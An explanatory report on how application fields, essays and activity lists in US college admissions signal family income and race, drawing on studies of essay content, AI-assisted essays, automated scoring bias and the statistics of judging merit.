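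Charter schools differ from traditional public schools more in location than in family income. More than half of charter students live in cities, compared with 29% of traditional public school students. A screener that treated "charter" as a sign of poverty would be relying on a difference of five percentage points.

### Why "private" covers such different families

A form that records only "public" or "private" puts a parish school and an expensive day school in the same category. *Facts and Studies*, from the Council for American Private Education, puts average high school tuition for 2011–12 at $9,790 for Catholic schools, $16,520 for other religious schools and $25,180 for nonsectarian schools. Prices have risen since. About 78% of private school students attend religious schools, so a student listed only as attending a private school is much more likely to attend a religious school than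 a nonsectarian one.

Catholic schools were once very cheap because priests and nuns taught for little pay and dioceses wanted to keep tuition affordable. In 1970, Catholic elementary schools charged an average of $873 in 2015 dollars, according to Education Next. As the number of clergy fell, schools hired more teachers at ordinary salaries, and by 2010 the average was $5,858. Many schools closed, and the share of private elementary students attending Catholic schools fell from 89% in 1965 to 42% in 2013.

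The remaining Catholic schools have become less typical of middle-income families. In 2011, 10% of children from high-income families attended a Catholic elementary school, compared with 3% of children from middle-income families. The figures were 6% and between 1% and 2% for nonsectarian schools, and 5% and 4% for other religious schools. These other religious schools, many of them evangelical, charged more on average than Catholic schools, but attending one was a much weaker sign of high income. So average tuition does not reliably rank school types by their students' family income. It also leaves out scholarships and discounts, and some families make sacrifices to pay for a religious education.

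These figures describe elementary schools, and high schools may differ. Still, a screener that assumed the same family income for all private schools would underestimate the income of the typical family at a nonsectarian school and overestimate that of many families at small Christian schools.

A school's name is a better indicator of family income than its type. An experienced admissions officer knows which private schools in the region are expensive, and a language model has probably seen a famous school's name many times in training. When a school is unfamiliar, either may have to rely on a word like "Academy" or "Saint" in the name, which is a poor guide to what the families earn.

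### Four hard cases

Suppose a bus driver's daughter has a full scholarship to a boarding school that charges $70,000 a year. Her school suggests that her family is rich, while her home ZIP code may suggest that it is poor. The school is a misleading sign of her family's income, but it does indicate that she has had small classes, many AP courses and a counselor with time to write about her. A reader who made the same allowances for her as for a student at an underfunded school would overlook those advantages. Assuming that her parents paid the fees would also be a mistake, because the reader would then miss what she lacks at home.

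Two lawyers buy a renovated house in a city neighborhood where most longtime residents rent. The ZIP code's median income is still below the national median, partly because the published figure pools data from several earlier years, so their son appears to come from a poor area. Like many rich families in cities, they send him to an independent day school. His application then shows a below-median ZIP code and an independent school, just as the scholarship student's does.

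According to Common App, 17,178 first-year applicants had this combination in 2024–25, or 4% of those from below-median ZIP codes. The count doesn't show how many were scholarship students and how many had rich parents. A fee waiver would usually distinguish the two groups. As more rich families move in, the neighborhood's median income will eventually pass the national median, and the children of the remaining renters will appear better off than they are.

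The type and name of a selective public school can both mislead a screener about family income. Stuyvesant High School in New York admits students by exam from across the city and charges no tuition, and a large share of them come from low-income families. Thomas Jefferson High School for Science and Technology in Virginia is also public and selective, but it draws its students from some of the richest counties in the country. A screener that used only the type would treat both like any neighborhood school, while one that recognized the names might infer wealth in both cases. Stuyvesant's ZIP code doesn't help either, because it covers part of lower Manhattan and most students live elsewhere.

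In a rural ZIP code, the owner of a large farm, the local doctor and the people who work for them may all be assigned the same median income. That median is often below the national figure, though housing also costs less. Because it is based on few survey answers, it can also change noticeably from year to year by chance. The type of high school adds little information, since there may be only one within thirty miles. A rural ZIP code is a fairly good sign of distance from resources such as advanced courses, and a rich farmer's child may have the same few courses to choose from as everyone else. Hughes and colleagues found that the number of Common App applicants from rural areas rose by 8% in 2025–26, compared with 3% for those from metropolitan areas.

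### Both fields also track race

US neighborhoods are segregated by race as well as by income. For decades, lenders refused mortgages in Black neighborhoods, and property deeds in many white ones barred Black buyers. Black families still tend to live in poorer neighborhoods than white families with the same income. A ZIP code's median income can therefore make a middle-income Black family look poorer than it is, and it gives a screener some information about race even among families with the same income.

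Common App counts Black, Latino, Native American and Pacific Islander applicants as underrepresented minorities. In 2023–24, these groups made up half of the applicants from below-median ZIP codes, nearly twice their share elsewhere. By the same rough method as before, living in a below-median ZIP code has a correlation of about 0.23 with belonging to one of these groups and 0.31 with fee-waiver eligibility. Whether an applicant's ZIP code is below the median is therefore not much better as a sign of income than as a sign of race.

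School type also correlates with race. Black and Hispanic students make up 63% of charter school students but about a quarter of private school students. Murnane and Reardon found that differences in income largely explain the racial gaps in private school enrollment. Even so, a screener that favored private schools would favor a group with relatively few Black and Hispanic students.

Both fields are controversial because they overlap with race. Since the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions in 2023, critics have argued that preferring applicants from certain ZIP codes can be a disguised racial preference. Supporters answer that growing up in a poor area holds back students of every race, and half of the applicants from below-median ZIP codes are not from the underrepresented groups. A screener that instead marked down everyone from a below-median ZIP code would also affect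 racial groups unequally, penalizing almost half of the underrepresented minority applicants and less than a quarter of the others.

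## Essays and activities as signs of income

If a college removed the fee-waiver answer, parents' education, address and high school from its applications, the essays and activity lists would still contain signs of family income. Students write about their own lives, and what a 17-year-old does with a summer depends partly on what the family can afford. Because essays and activities differ even between next-door neighbors, they can also indicate income differences within a ZIP code.

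### How software turns an essay into numbers

Alvero, Giebel and colleagues (2021), in *Essay Content is Strongly Related to Household Income and SAT Scores*, studied a random sample of about 60,000 people who applied to the University of California in November 2016. Applicants answered four of eight questions in up to 350 words each, for a total of roughly 240,000 essays. The university also supplied applicants' SAT scores and self-reported household income. The researchers joined each applicant's four essays into one document and measured it in two ways.

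The first was a topic model, a program that starts without a list of subjects. It groups words that tend to appear in the same essays, such as "baseball," "bat" and "glove," into topics. The program found 70 topics, and the researchers named each one after looking at its most typical words. The topic they called "Travel," for example, included "island," "Italy" and "Japan." The program then represents each applicant's writing as 70 percentages, one per topic, that add up to 100%. One applicant's writing might be 12% engineering, 9% family and almost no travel.

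The second method used a commercial program called Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), which relies on a fixed dictionary. It produced 89 measures for each applicant, including the number of commas, the proportion of long words, and how often pronouns, verbs and words about family or health appeared. Many of these measures reflect an applicant's writing style, while topics mostly reflect the content.

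The researchers then looked for the weighted sum of these numbers that best predicted income. They fitted the weights on 90% of the applicants and tested them on the other 10%, repeating this until each tenth of the sample had been used for testing. A model that had only memorized the essays it was fitted on would do badly on this test.

### Essays compared with SAT scores

The table shows how much of the variation in reported income each kind of information explained. At 0%, a prediction is no better than guessing the average income for everyone, and at 100% it is exact.

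| | All four essays | Essay on a significant challenge | Essay on creativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics | 16.1% | 10.5% | 5.6% |
| LIWC measures | 12.9% | 9.7% | 6.5% |
| SAT score of the same applicants | 11.9% | 11.7% | 10.7% |

With all four essays, topics predicted income better than SAT scores did, and the LIWC measures did slightly better than the SAT. With only one essay, the SAT was the better predictor for both of the essay questions the researchers tested separately. The well-known finding that essays track income more closely than the SAT therefore applies to about 1,400 words per applicant, while the main Common App essay has a limit of 650. Essays about a challenge revealed more about income than essays about creativity, perhaps because many of the challenges involved money.

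None of these links is strong enough to identify one applicant's income. An explained share of 16% corresponds to a correlation of 0.40, and 12% to 0.34. Guessing income from topics would typically produce an error only about 8% smaller than guessing the average for everyone. But over thousands of applicants, a screener that favored some topics could noticeably favor one income group.

The essays predicted SAT scores much better than they predicted income. Topics explained 49% of the variation in scores, and LIWC measures explained 44%. Applicants with high scores used more commas (a correlation of 0.43) and longer words (0.38), and wrote more on topics that the researchers labeled "seeking answers" (0.57) and "human nature" (0.53). Those with low scores wrote more about time management and family. The LIWC measures correlated with income in a similar pattern. Standard readability formulas,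 which score a text by features such as sentence length, explained less than 2% of the variation in income.

Income accounts for only part of the link between essays and test scores. When Alvero and colleagues divided the applicants into ten income groups, essays still explained about 40% of the variation in SAT scores among middle-income applicants and 25% to 30% among the richest. The same sentences can therefore reflect both test performance and income. A program that learned to reward essays typical of high scorers would probably reward richer applicants too.

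### Sorting essays by the writer's income

An earlier study by the same research group, *AI and Holistic Review* (Alvero, Arthurs and colleagues, 2020), shows which words distinguish richer from poorer applicants. It used 283,676 essays by 93,136 applicants to an unnamed selective public university system. All the applicants identified as Latinx, so differences in writing between Latinx applicants and other groups cannot explain the results. The words might be different in another group.

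The median reported income was $43,000. The researchers trained several programs to decide from a single essay whether the writer's family income was above or below the median. A coin toss would be right half the time. The simplest program, which compares how often each word occurs in the two groups, was right 63% to 65% of the time. A neural network, which can pick up more complicated patterns, was right 65% to 69% of the time. The small improvement suggests that word counts contain most of the information these programs could use.

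Applicants below the median income used "undocumented" 6.5 times as often as those above it, "rent" 5.6 times as often and "bills" 3.7 times as often. Applicants above the median used "scouting" and "eagle" (presumably from Eagle Scout) 7 times as often, "Switzerland" 6.9 times and "rowing" 6 times.

Another word that signaled lower income was "upward," presumably from Upward Bound, one of the programs that qualify a student for a fee waiver. A college that hid the waiver field would also have to edit such essays to conceal income.

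The program was wrong about one essay in three. Some of those errors are unavoidable, since families with incomes of $42,000 and $44,000 fall on different sides of the income cutoff but live much the same way. The researchers tested one essay at a time, and a screener with all of an applicant's essays would probably do better.

### How reliable the reported incomes are

In both essay studies, applicants reported their family income themselves, and many 17-year-olds don't know what their parents earn. In the 2020 study, some students gave an income of zero and others seem to have answered in thousands, typing 45 for $45,000. The researchers removed everyone who reported less than $10,000. They did the same in the 2021 study, removing 1,911 applicants.

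That rule removes obvious mistakes, but also any families who really were that poor. Alvero and colleagues noted that their programs became more accurate without these students, and took this as evidence that the figures were unhelpful. But some of the figures may have been correct, and the essays just hard to classify. In that case, the programs would do worse on a real applicant pool than the published accuracy suggests.

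Income mistakes above $10,000 stayed in the data. If they were random, they weakened the measured link between income and everything else, including the SAT, so they affect the exact percentages more than the comparison between essays and test scores. Even a correct income figure would leave out wealth, as the fee waiver mostly does.

### Activities, leadership and awards

Many activities require families to pay for lessons, coaching, equipment or travel, and students who have jobs or look after siblings have less time for them. Richer schools also tend to offer more clubs and teams.

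*Inequality beyond Standardized Tests* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2024) measured the result in 6,054,104 applications from 873,615 Common App users. The students applied in the 2018–19 and 2019–20 seasons, almost all before the pandemic, and each applied to at least one college that admits at most 40% of applicants. About 26% had a fee waiver.

The Common App has room for ten activities, each with 50 characters for positions and honors and 150 for a description. The researchers wrote a dictionary of terms that indicate the top role in an activity, such as "captain," "president" and "founder," and another for awards and distinctions, such as "prize" and "1st place." They added exceptions for phrases such as "interned for the CEO." To check the method, they had three people rate 320 descriptions for leadership and another 320 for awards. The program's results matched the raters' about as often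 as the raters' matched each other's, though both rates were lower for awards than for leadership.

Students without a fee waiver reported an average of 1.05 activities in which they held the top role, 59% more than the 0.66 reported by students with a waiver. They also reported 73% more activities with awards. Private school students listed 19% more activities overall than public school students, 37% more athletic activities, and 25% more activities with awards.

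These gaps nearly disappear when leadership is measured as a share of the activities listed. Students in almost every group held the top role in 13% to 15% of their activities, and 22% to 27% of activities came with an award. Students from richer families differed mainly in having more activities, and were not much more likely to lead any particular one.

A screener's design therefore affects how strongly it responds to income. Suppose one student lists ten activities and was captain or president in two, while another lists five and led one. A program that counts titles ranks the first student higher, but a program that uses the share of activities with a title ranks them equally. One drawback of using shares is that a student who leads their only activity would score 100%. Park and colleagues suggest reducing the maximum number of activities to four or five instead. They report that Lafayette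 College decided in fall 2023 to consider only six.

The researchers also compared students at the same high school whose test scores were in the top 5% nationally. Among these students, those with a fee waiver listed only 0.125 fewer activities than the others, about 2% of the overall average of 6.86. First-generation students still listed 0.69 fewer activities (10%) and had 0.43 fewer activities with awards (26% of the overall average for activities with awards). Among high scorers, the activity list is a stronger sign of parents' education than of whether the family qualifies for a waiver. Parents who went to college may know more about what selective colleges look for, or how to describe an activity in 150 characters.

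The number of leadership roles is a weak sign of an individual applicant's income. Students with and without fee waivers both average about one, so a single captaincy is little evidence of income. The kind of activity may be a stronger sign, as the word "rowing" was in the essays. In activities related to culture and identity, students with fee waivers held slightly more top roles than similar students without them, the reverse of the usual pattern.

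### What students say and how they say it

A college that wanted to hide applicants' income might have software correct the grammar and even out the prose of every essay before anyone scored it. How well this would work depends on how much richer and poorer students' essays differ in style rather than content. Kunievsky and Pertusi (2026), in *Content vs. Form*, studied this question with 20,759 persuasive essays by US students in grades 6 to 12, using eligibility for federal assistance as their measure of low SES. Trained raters had scored the essays from 1 to 6. Students who were not eligible averaged 3.65 and eligible students 2.98, a gap of 0.67 points.

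To separate content from style, the researchers created what they call a "generated panel," a set of rewrites of each essay that keep its argument but change its style:

1. They trained one model to predict the raters' scores from the better-off students' essays and another from the poorer students' essays.
2. The language model GPT-4o rewrote every essay at six levels, from clumsy to polished, with instructions to keep the argument the same. A second check by GPT-4o removed rewrites that changed it, which was at most 4% at any level.
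3. The researchers averaged the predicted scores of each essay's rewrites. Because all essays now came in the same range of styles, differences between these averages measure content.
4. They subtracted that average from the predicted score of the original essay. What is left measures the student's own style.
5. They ran the poorer students' original essays through both scoring models. Any difference between the two predictions reflects scoring standards, since the text is the same.

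The method treats the original essay's score as the sum of a content part, C, and a style part, R. The rewrites average C + k, where k is the effect of the six artificial styles and is the same for everyone. When the researchers compare the two groups' rewrites, k cancels and only the difference in C remains.

Content accounted for 0.46 points of the gap (69%), style for 0.17 (26%) and scoring standards for about 0.03 (5%). The content share ranged from 67% to 76% across four alternative versions of the analysis. The highest figure came from asking GPT-4o to rewrite each essay without naming a level, so polishing every essay this way would leave about three-quarters of the gap.

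The assumption that k is the same for both groups held fairly well, since moving from one style level to another changed both groups' predicted scores by nearly the same amount. But "content" here means everything a rewrite leaves unchanged, which is broader than the quality of a student's ideas. Better-off students wrote 22% more words, and a rewrite that keeps every point probably keeps much of that difference. The scoring models also used some of the students' personal characteristics, which are the same in every rewrite, so any effect they have on the predicted score counts as content.

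Style and content also overlap heavily in real writing. Measures of style alone explained 71% to 75% of the variation in the raters' scores, and adding a numerical summary of the text's meaning raised this by only one or two percentage points. The 69% figure is a reasonable estimate under the method's assumptions, but other definitions of style could produce a different split.

These were school essays on assigned questions, and college applicants are older and choose more of their own material. Style accounted for 29% of the gap in grade 6 and 42% in grade 11, so it may matter more in admissions than the overall figure implies. But an applicant who can write about a trip to Switzerland or an overdue rent bill also reveals more through content than a student who has to argue about summer projects, and correcting the prose would not change the subject.

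### Fee waivers and AI-assisted essays

Since late 2022, applicants have been able to polish their essays with a language model. In *The Digital Divide in Generative AI*, Lee, Borchers and colleagues (2026) studied 81,663 applications to a selective, engineering-focused US university from the 2019–20 season to 2023–24. They treated 2023–24 as the first season in which ChatGPT was widely available, and used fee waivers to measure low socioeconomic status.

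The researchers had no record of who had used AI, so they estimated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much of each essay resembled AI writing. They did this by comparing its wording with essays from before ChatGPT and with essays GPT-4o wrote on the same questions. In 2023–24 the estimate averaged 0.102 for applicants with fee waivers and 0.080 for the others. About 40% of each group showed no sign of AI. The researchers classed 22.7% of applicants with waivers as heavy users, compared with 18.7% of those without.

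A low estimate is weak evidence that an individual applicant used AI. The method gave averages of about 0.03 to 0.05 even for essays written before ChatGPT existed, so an essay that scores 0.05 may well be entirely human-written. The difference among heavy users is more convincing. It fits the idea that students who cannot pay for an essay coach use a free chatbot instead, although the data cannot show why anyone used one.

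Essays by applicants with and without fee waivers also became more alike. In 2020, applicants with waivers used shorter words and simpler sentences on average. By 2024 most of that difference had disappeared, and among essays with signs of AI, average word length was nearly the same in both groups (4.72 and 4.71 letters). Applicants with waivers still wrote slightly shorter essays with a less varied vocabulary. The University of California essays date from 2016, so some of the links between style and income in that study have probably weakened since.

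Applicants with more AI-like essays were less likely to be admitted, especially if they had waivers. At an AI-use estimate of 0.13, where the heavy-use group begins, the odds of a favorable decision were about 11% lower for applicants without waivers and 22% lower for those with them, compared with similar applicants whose essays showed no sign of AI. Lee and colleagues controlled for grades, test scores, type of school and other recorded facts, and counted a place on the waiting list as a favorable decision.

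The difference looks smaller in percentage points. In 2023–24, 26.3% of applicants without waivers and 12.3% of those with them got a favorable decision. Starting from those rates, the lower odds would reduce the share of favorable decisions by about 2.3 points for applicants without waivers and 2.5 points for those with them. Applicants with waivers would still lose a larger share of their chances, a fifth compared with less than a tenth.

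The penalty may have been larger because applicants with waivers used AI in ways that were easier to notice, or because readers were more suspicious of polished prose when the rest of the file suggested a poor family. The researchers raise both possibilities but could test neither. Adding measures of vocabulary and sentence structure reduced the difference between the groups by only 7%, so these features explain little of it. Weaker applicants may also have relied more on AI in ways that grades and test scores don't capture.

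The overall gap in favorable decisions between the two groups grew from 10.7 percentage points before ChatGPT to 14.0 in 2023–24. AI is only one possible cause. The Supreme Court ruled on race-conscious admissions in June 2023, and the two groups' rates had already diverged in 2022, probably because testing policies changed during the pandemic.

### A second study of AI-written essays

*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) examines 7,462 applications submitted to a US master's program in public policy between 2020 and 2025. In 2025, 56% of applicants submitted at least one essay that a commercial detector classified as mainly AI-written, although the program forbade it. Before ChatGPT, the detector flagged fewer than 1% of applicants.

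This study has no direct bearing on family income. The researchers compared AI use by nationality, age, test scores and undergraduate major, and the one large difference was between international applicants (69%) and domestic ones (39%). Nationality doesn't reliably indicate income here, because international applicants to an American master's program can be rich or poor.

This study does help answer a question the fee-waiver study leaves open: whether readers notice AI writing and mark it down. In the 2023 and 2024 rounds, each AI-written essay was associated with a drop of about 1.5 percentage points in the chance of admission, after adjusting for around 400 other facts about the applicant. When the researchers also adjusted for essay quality, the drop grew to 2.6 points, because AI had improved the writing, especially its grammar and clarity, and this had hidden part of the penalty.

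Isley and colleagues also gave five admissions officers up to 100 essays each, half of which the detector had flagged as AI-written. Using the officers' ratings, one could pick out the flagged essay from a pair with one of each kind about 70% of the time. The officers also gave lower marks to essays they suspected were AI-written, even after the researchers adjusted for quality and for whether the detector had flagged the essay. Readers at other colleges may therefore also penalize suspected AI use. The experiment did not test whether readers suspect a low-income applicant more readily than a rich one with the same essay.

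### Whether essay scorers infer the writer's background

An automated scorer could infer income from an essay and let that inference affect the score. The first step is possible in principle. Kunievsky and Pertusi converted school essays into numbers with BERT, an older language model, and used only those numbers to predict which students were eligible for federal assistance. Given one essay from each group, the prediction would identify the better-off writer about 70% of the time. This shows that a language model's representation of an essay contains information about income, but not that a model uses that information when it assigns a score.

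Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, looked for a connection between what GPT-4o inferred about writers and how it scored their essays. They asked it to infer each writer's gender and first language, but not income, from essays in the same collection, and allowed it to answer "uncertain." They asked it to score the essays in separate sessions.

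When GPT-4o gave a definite answer, it was right about gender 86% to 96% of the time and about first language 75% to 87% of the time, depending on the essay topic. But in five of the six topics, 93% to 97% of the students were native English speakers, so a program that always answered "native" would have been right about first language more often across all the essays.

The model's scores were more biased by first language when it had correctly inferred a student's first language. For some topics, its scoring errors for non-native speakers were also larger when it had recognized them as non-native. These estimates come from few students, as five of the topics had between 26 and 60 essays by non-native speakers.

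Even a reliable pattern of this kind would not prove that the inference changed the score. Unusual phrases in an essay make it easier to recognize a non-native speaker and may also make the essay harder to score accurately. The inference and the scoring errors could then occur together without one causing the other.

Earlier research that Yang and colleagues cite did find scoring biases related to economic background. One comparison found that three scoring models had different biases by gender, race and socioeconomic status. Another found that models trained on a single essay topic were more biased by economic background than models trained across topics. A scorer can produce such a bias without inferring anything about the family, by rewarding features that are more common in richer students' writing. To tell whether a model is making inferences about the family or only rewarding those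 features, researchers have to give it the same essay with different information about the writer, as some have done with labels for a student's school or class.

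## Whether a sign of advantage says anything about merit

Suppose a screener rates the same application differently with a fee waiver than without one. People who agree about every fact in the file can still disagree about which rating should be higher. Some of that disagreement is about evidence, such as how well poorer students do in college, and some is about what "merit" means.

### Three ways to respond to the same field

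In a merit reading, a screener treats a sign of advantage as evidence that the applicant is more capable. It rates an applicant lower for having a fee waiver, or higher for attending an expensive private school, when everything else is equal. Hardship credit raises an applicant's chances because a field in the application signals disadvantage, whatever the applicant has achieved. Contextual reading judges achievements against the opportunities the applicant had.

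Hardship credit and contextual reading are easy to confuse because they often favor the same people. Suppose a girl with a fee waiver attends a school that offers four AP courses. If she took all four, a contextual reader would be more impressed than if she had taken four at a school that offered twenty-five. If she took none, she could still get hardship credit, but contextual reading wouldn't help her, because the courses were available. A college can give hardship credit simply because it wants to educate more students from poor families, without claiming anything about their ability. A contextual reader, however, is judging that the applicant's achievement was harder than it looks.

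### Three meanings of merit

Merit can mean what an applicant knows and can do now, how well they are likely to do later (in college grades or a career, for example), or what they have achieved relative to their opportunities.

Two applicants can rank differently depending on whether merit means what they know now, what they did with their opportunities, or how well they will do later. One applicant has finished multivariable calculus with a private tutor. Another taught herself basic calculus from a library book because her school stops at algebra. The first knows more mathematics now, but the second probably did more with what she had. The first will probably find the opening semester of college physics easier, but it is unclear who will do better by the final year.

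Whether family income is relevant to merit depends on what merit means. If it means present attainment, and a test accurately measures what applicants know, their income adds no information. If it means achievement relative to opportunity, judging it requires income or similar information. If it means later performance, researchers can check whether income helps predict it beyond what grades and scores already predict.

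### The statistical argument for a merit reading

In 1972, the economist Edmund Phelps proposed a theory of "statistical discrimination", in which employers judge workers partly by the average of their group. Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, set out his model for race and sex, but the mathematics is the same for income groups.

A test score equals a person's true level plus a random error, such as a good or bad day. The best estimate of the true level is then

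estimate = r × score + (1 − r) × group mean

where r is the reliability of the score. It equals the variance of true levels divided by the variance of scores, so a perfect test has an r of 1 and a useless one has an r of 0.

In an invented example, r is 0.9 and two applicants both score 1400. The first comes from a group with a mean of 1200, and the second from a poorer group with a mean of 1000. The estimates are:

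- 0.9 × 1400 + 0.1 × 1200 = 1380
- 0.9 × 1400 + 0.1 × 1000 = 1360

Both estimates are below 1400 because high scorers have had good luck more often than bad. The second is lower because true levels near 1400 are rarer in the poorer group, so a larger share of its students who scored 1400 had good luck.

The difference of 20 points is (1 − r) times the gap between the means. The group matters less when the evidence about the individual is better. With a reliability of 0.6, the difference would be 80 points. If both applicants took the test twice and averaged 1400, the reliability of the average would be about 0.95 and the difference would shrink to about 10 points.

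The argument depends on accurate averages for the right group. A screener that also sees grades and courses should use the average for poorer applicants with similar grades and courses, which is likely to be much closer to the average for richer applicants with similar records. *Dropping Standardized Testing for Admissions Trades Off Information and Access* (2020) extends Phelps's model to several features at once and to applicants with unequal access to a test. Aigner and Cain argue that competition would drive out employers who persistently misjudge a group. Correction is much weaker for colleges, because they rarely learn how rejected applicants would have done.

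The formula also assumes that the score is equally reliable in both groups. If both groups average 1100 but r is 0.9 in one and 0.8 in the other, a score of 1400 gives estimates of 1370 and 1340, although neither group is more able on average. At a score of 900, the order reverses, and the estimates are 920 and 940.

Even with accurate inputs, the method underestimates able applicants more if they come from the poorer group, a problem that critics of statistical discrimination emphasize. Applicants whose true level is 1400 would get an average estimate of 1380 in the richer group and 1360 in the poorer one. Aigner and Cain do not count this as discrimination against a group, because each group's average estimate still matches its average ability. But it disadvantages able students in the poorer group, whom many colleges say they are looking for.

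### The argument for reading the same score upward

The opposite argument is that disadvantage lowers scores at equal ability. A student who has never seen a practice test may score lower than a tutored student who understands the material equally well. If so, a poorer applicant's 1400 shows more ability than a richer applicant's 1400.

Both corrections can apply at once, because this argument concerns a systematic error and Phelps's concerns a random one. Aigner and Cain note that if one group's scores are too low by a constant amount, an employer can add that amount back and then use the formula as before. Suppose disadvantage lowers every score in the poorer group by 50 points. The poorer applicant's corrected score is 1450, the group's corrected mean is 1050, and the estimate is 0.9 × 1450 + 0.1 × 1050 = 1410, which is now 30 points above the richer applicant's 1380.

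With these numbers, the two applicants tie if disadvantage lowers the poorer applicant's score by exactly 20 points. If the effect is smaller, the merit reading gives the better estimate, and if it is larger, the poorer applicant should come out ahead. Choosing the direction of the correction therefore requires measuring how much disadvantage lowers scores.

Whether a test score needs correction also depends on what "ability" means. A student whose school never taught trigonometry will miss the trigonometry questions. The score accurately records what the student knows, but it may be far too low as a measure of what the student could learn with good teaching.

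### Do test scores underestimate poorer students?

The SAT helps predict college grades even after controlling for socioeconomic status (SES), which suggests that it measures more than family wealth, despite what critics sometimes say. *The Role of Socioeconomic Status in SAT-Grade Relationships and in College Admissions Decisions* (Sackett et al., 2012) used data from 143,606 students at 110 colleges and universities. Adding SAT scores to high school grades improved predictions of college grades, and controlling for SES hardly changed the improvement. The researchers found similar results in University of California data. The College Board, which owns the SAT, funded the research, and Sackett advises it.

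A follow-up by Rigdon, Kostal and colleagues (2014), *The Role of Socioeconomic Status in SAT–Freshman Grade Relationships*, analyzed men, women and several racial and ethnic groups separately. Father's education was the strongest SES predictor of first-year grades in every group except Asian students. But the paper also cites research showing that SES as a whole adds only slightly to what the SAT and high school grades already predict, so the evidence on first-year grades doesn't support a large correction for SES in either direction.

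A more direct test is to compare richer and poorer students who have the same score. If the test underestimates poorer students, they should get better college grades than their scores predict. Friedman, Sacerdote and colleagues (2025), in *Standardized Test Scores and Academic Performance at Ivy-Plus Colleges*, did this with 14,620 first-year students at several of the twelve "Ivy-Plus" colleges (the Ivy League, Stanford, MIT, Duke and Chicago). They held high school grades and other recorded facts fixed. At an SAT score of 1400, the differences in first-year grade average, on a four-point scale, were:

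| Group | Compared with other students |
|---|---|
| First-generation | 0.068 lower |
| Low-income | 0.040 lower |
| From a less advantaged high school | 0.028 lower (could be chance) |

None of these groups did better than their scores predicted. The paper describes the low-income group in one place as families with incomes below $91,800 and in another as the bottom fifth of incomes, but the result for this group is in the same direction as for the others.

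The gaps are small in everyday terms. One B+ in place of an A− in a year of eight courses lowers the average by 0.05. The gaps look larger when compared with SAT scores, because 100 SAT points predicted a difference of only about 0.105 in grade average. Being first-generation mattered about as much as 65 SAT points, and low income about as much as 38.

These results support a modest merit reading for first-year grades, but there are two reasons for caution. One is that colleges had already selected these students. Friedman and colleagues point out that applicants admitted with low scores usually have other strengths. They argue that this would not distort the comparison if those strengths were related to scores in the same way in each group. That condition may not hold if a college selects more strictly among richer applicants with a given score, because the richer students it admits will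 have more of those other strengths.

Dartmouth College does appear to select this way. *How Test Optional Policies in College Admissions Disproportionately Harm High Achieving Applicants* (Sacerdote, Staiger and Tine, 2025) counts applicants as less advantaged if they were first-generation, attended a high school in the most disadvantaged fifth or lived in a neighborhood with below-median income. When Dartmouth still required test scores, it admitted 8.0% of less advantaged applicants who scored 1400 to 1440, compared with 3.8% of other applicants in that range.

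The other reason is that advantage also affects first-year grades. A student who works twenty hours a week, or whose school offered no calculus, may have a bad first year and then catch up, which first-year grades can't show.

Dartmouth's admissions figures also show contextual reading in practice. The college admitted less advantaged applicants at twice the rate of other applicants with the same score, although those who enrolled did no better in their first year than other students with that score. Sacerdote and colleagues conclude that the college was "not merely maximizing" first-year grades. They suggest that high scores achieved despite obstacles impressed admissions officers, who may also have wanted to increase social mobility. The first motive is contextual reading, and the second is closer to hardship credit.

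Later, when scores were optional, some applicants sent theirs but asked Dartmouth not to use them, so the researchers could see scores that the admissions officers ignored. Among less advantaged applicants with scores of at least 1420, the estimated chance of admission was 10.2% if Dartmouth used the score and 2.9% if it did not. More advantaged applicants gained much less from a high score. A flat hardship credit would not explain that difference. Contextual reading could, and so could the simpler explanation the researchers favor, that Dartmouth already knew the richer applicants' schools well and learned less from their scores.

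### Legacy status, athletics and private schools

Some signs of advantage mark families far richer than those just above the fee-waiver limits. *Diversifying Society's Leaders?* (Chetty, Deming and Friedman, 2023) linked college admissions records to parents' tax returns, which measure income much better than ZIP codes or students' own guesses. It compared Ivy-Plus applicants from the richest 1% of families (above $611,000 a year) with those from middle-class families ($91,000 to $114,000). At equal test scores, the colleges were 58% more likely to admit the richer applicants. At leading public universities, the two groups had almost the same chance of admission.

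An average Ivy-Plus class of 1,650 had 168 more students from the top 1% than it would have had if they attended at the middle-class rate for their scores. Admissions practices accounted for 114 of them:

- 52 through preferences for "legacies," the children of the college's own graduates
- 35 through higher ratings for non-academic strengths, such as activities and leadership
- 27 through the recruitment of athletes

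Sackett and colleagues had found that enrolled students closely resembled their college's applicants in SES, and concluded that low-SES students were missing mainly because fewer of them applied. The two findings are compatible because this one is about broad differences in SES at 110 colleges, while the other is about the very top of the income scale at twelve colleges.

The higher admission rate for legacies could reflect merit if graduates' children have strengths that the records miss. Chetty and colleagues tested this by looking at the same students' applications to other Ivy-Plus colleges, where those strengths should also help them get in. Legacies were about four times as likely as similar applicants to get into the parent's college, but only slightly more likely to get into the others.

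Private schools explain much of the difference in non-academic ratings. Applicants from non-religious private schools were twice as likely to get in as applicants with the same scores, demographics and parental income from public schools in affluent areas. Admissions officers rated the private school applicants no higher academically, but gave them much higher non-academic ratings, partly because their teachers and counselors wrote stronger letters. The comparison doesn't prove that the schools caused the advantage, since families choose schools for many reasons.

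The researchers then asked which credentials predicted success after college. A direct comparison would overstate how well being a legacy or an athlete predicts success, because legacies and athletes get into colleges that improve their prospects. In the 2026 journal version, attending an Ivy-Plus college instead of an average leading public university raises a student's chance of reaching the top 1% of earners by 50%. So the researchers took applicants whom the colleges had admitted or waitlisted and adjusted each person's result to what it would probably have been at an average Ivy-Plus college.

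After the adjustment, applicants with a high academic rating were 3.6 percentage points more likely to reach the top 1% (from a base of 11.4%), 6.7 points more likely to attend an elite graduate school (from 8.4%), and 7.3 points more likely to work at a prestigious firm (from 22.4%). High non-academic ratings predicted none of the three. Legacies were 1.1 points less likely to reach the top 1%, and recruited athletes were less likely to attend an elite graduate school or work at a prestigious firm.

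This is fairly strong evidence that these particular advantages are not signs of merit. It gives little support to a screener that favors private school applicants over public school applicants with equal scores, or that counts the titles and awards that richer students list in greater numbers. Chetty and colleagues say that their tests don't settle what colleges should value. A college may, for example, want a good hockey team or an orchestra.

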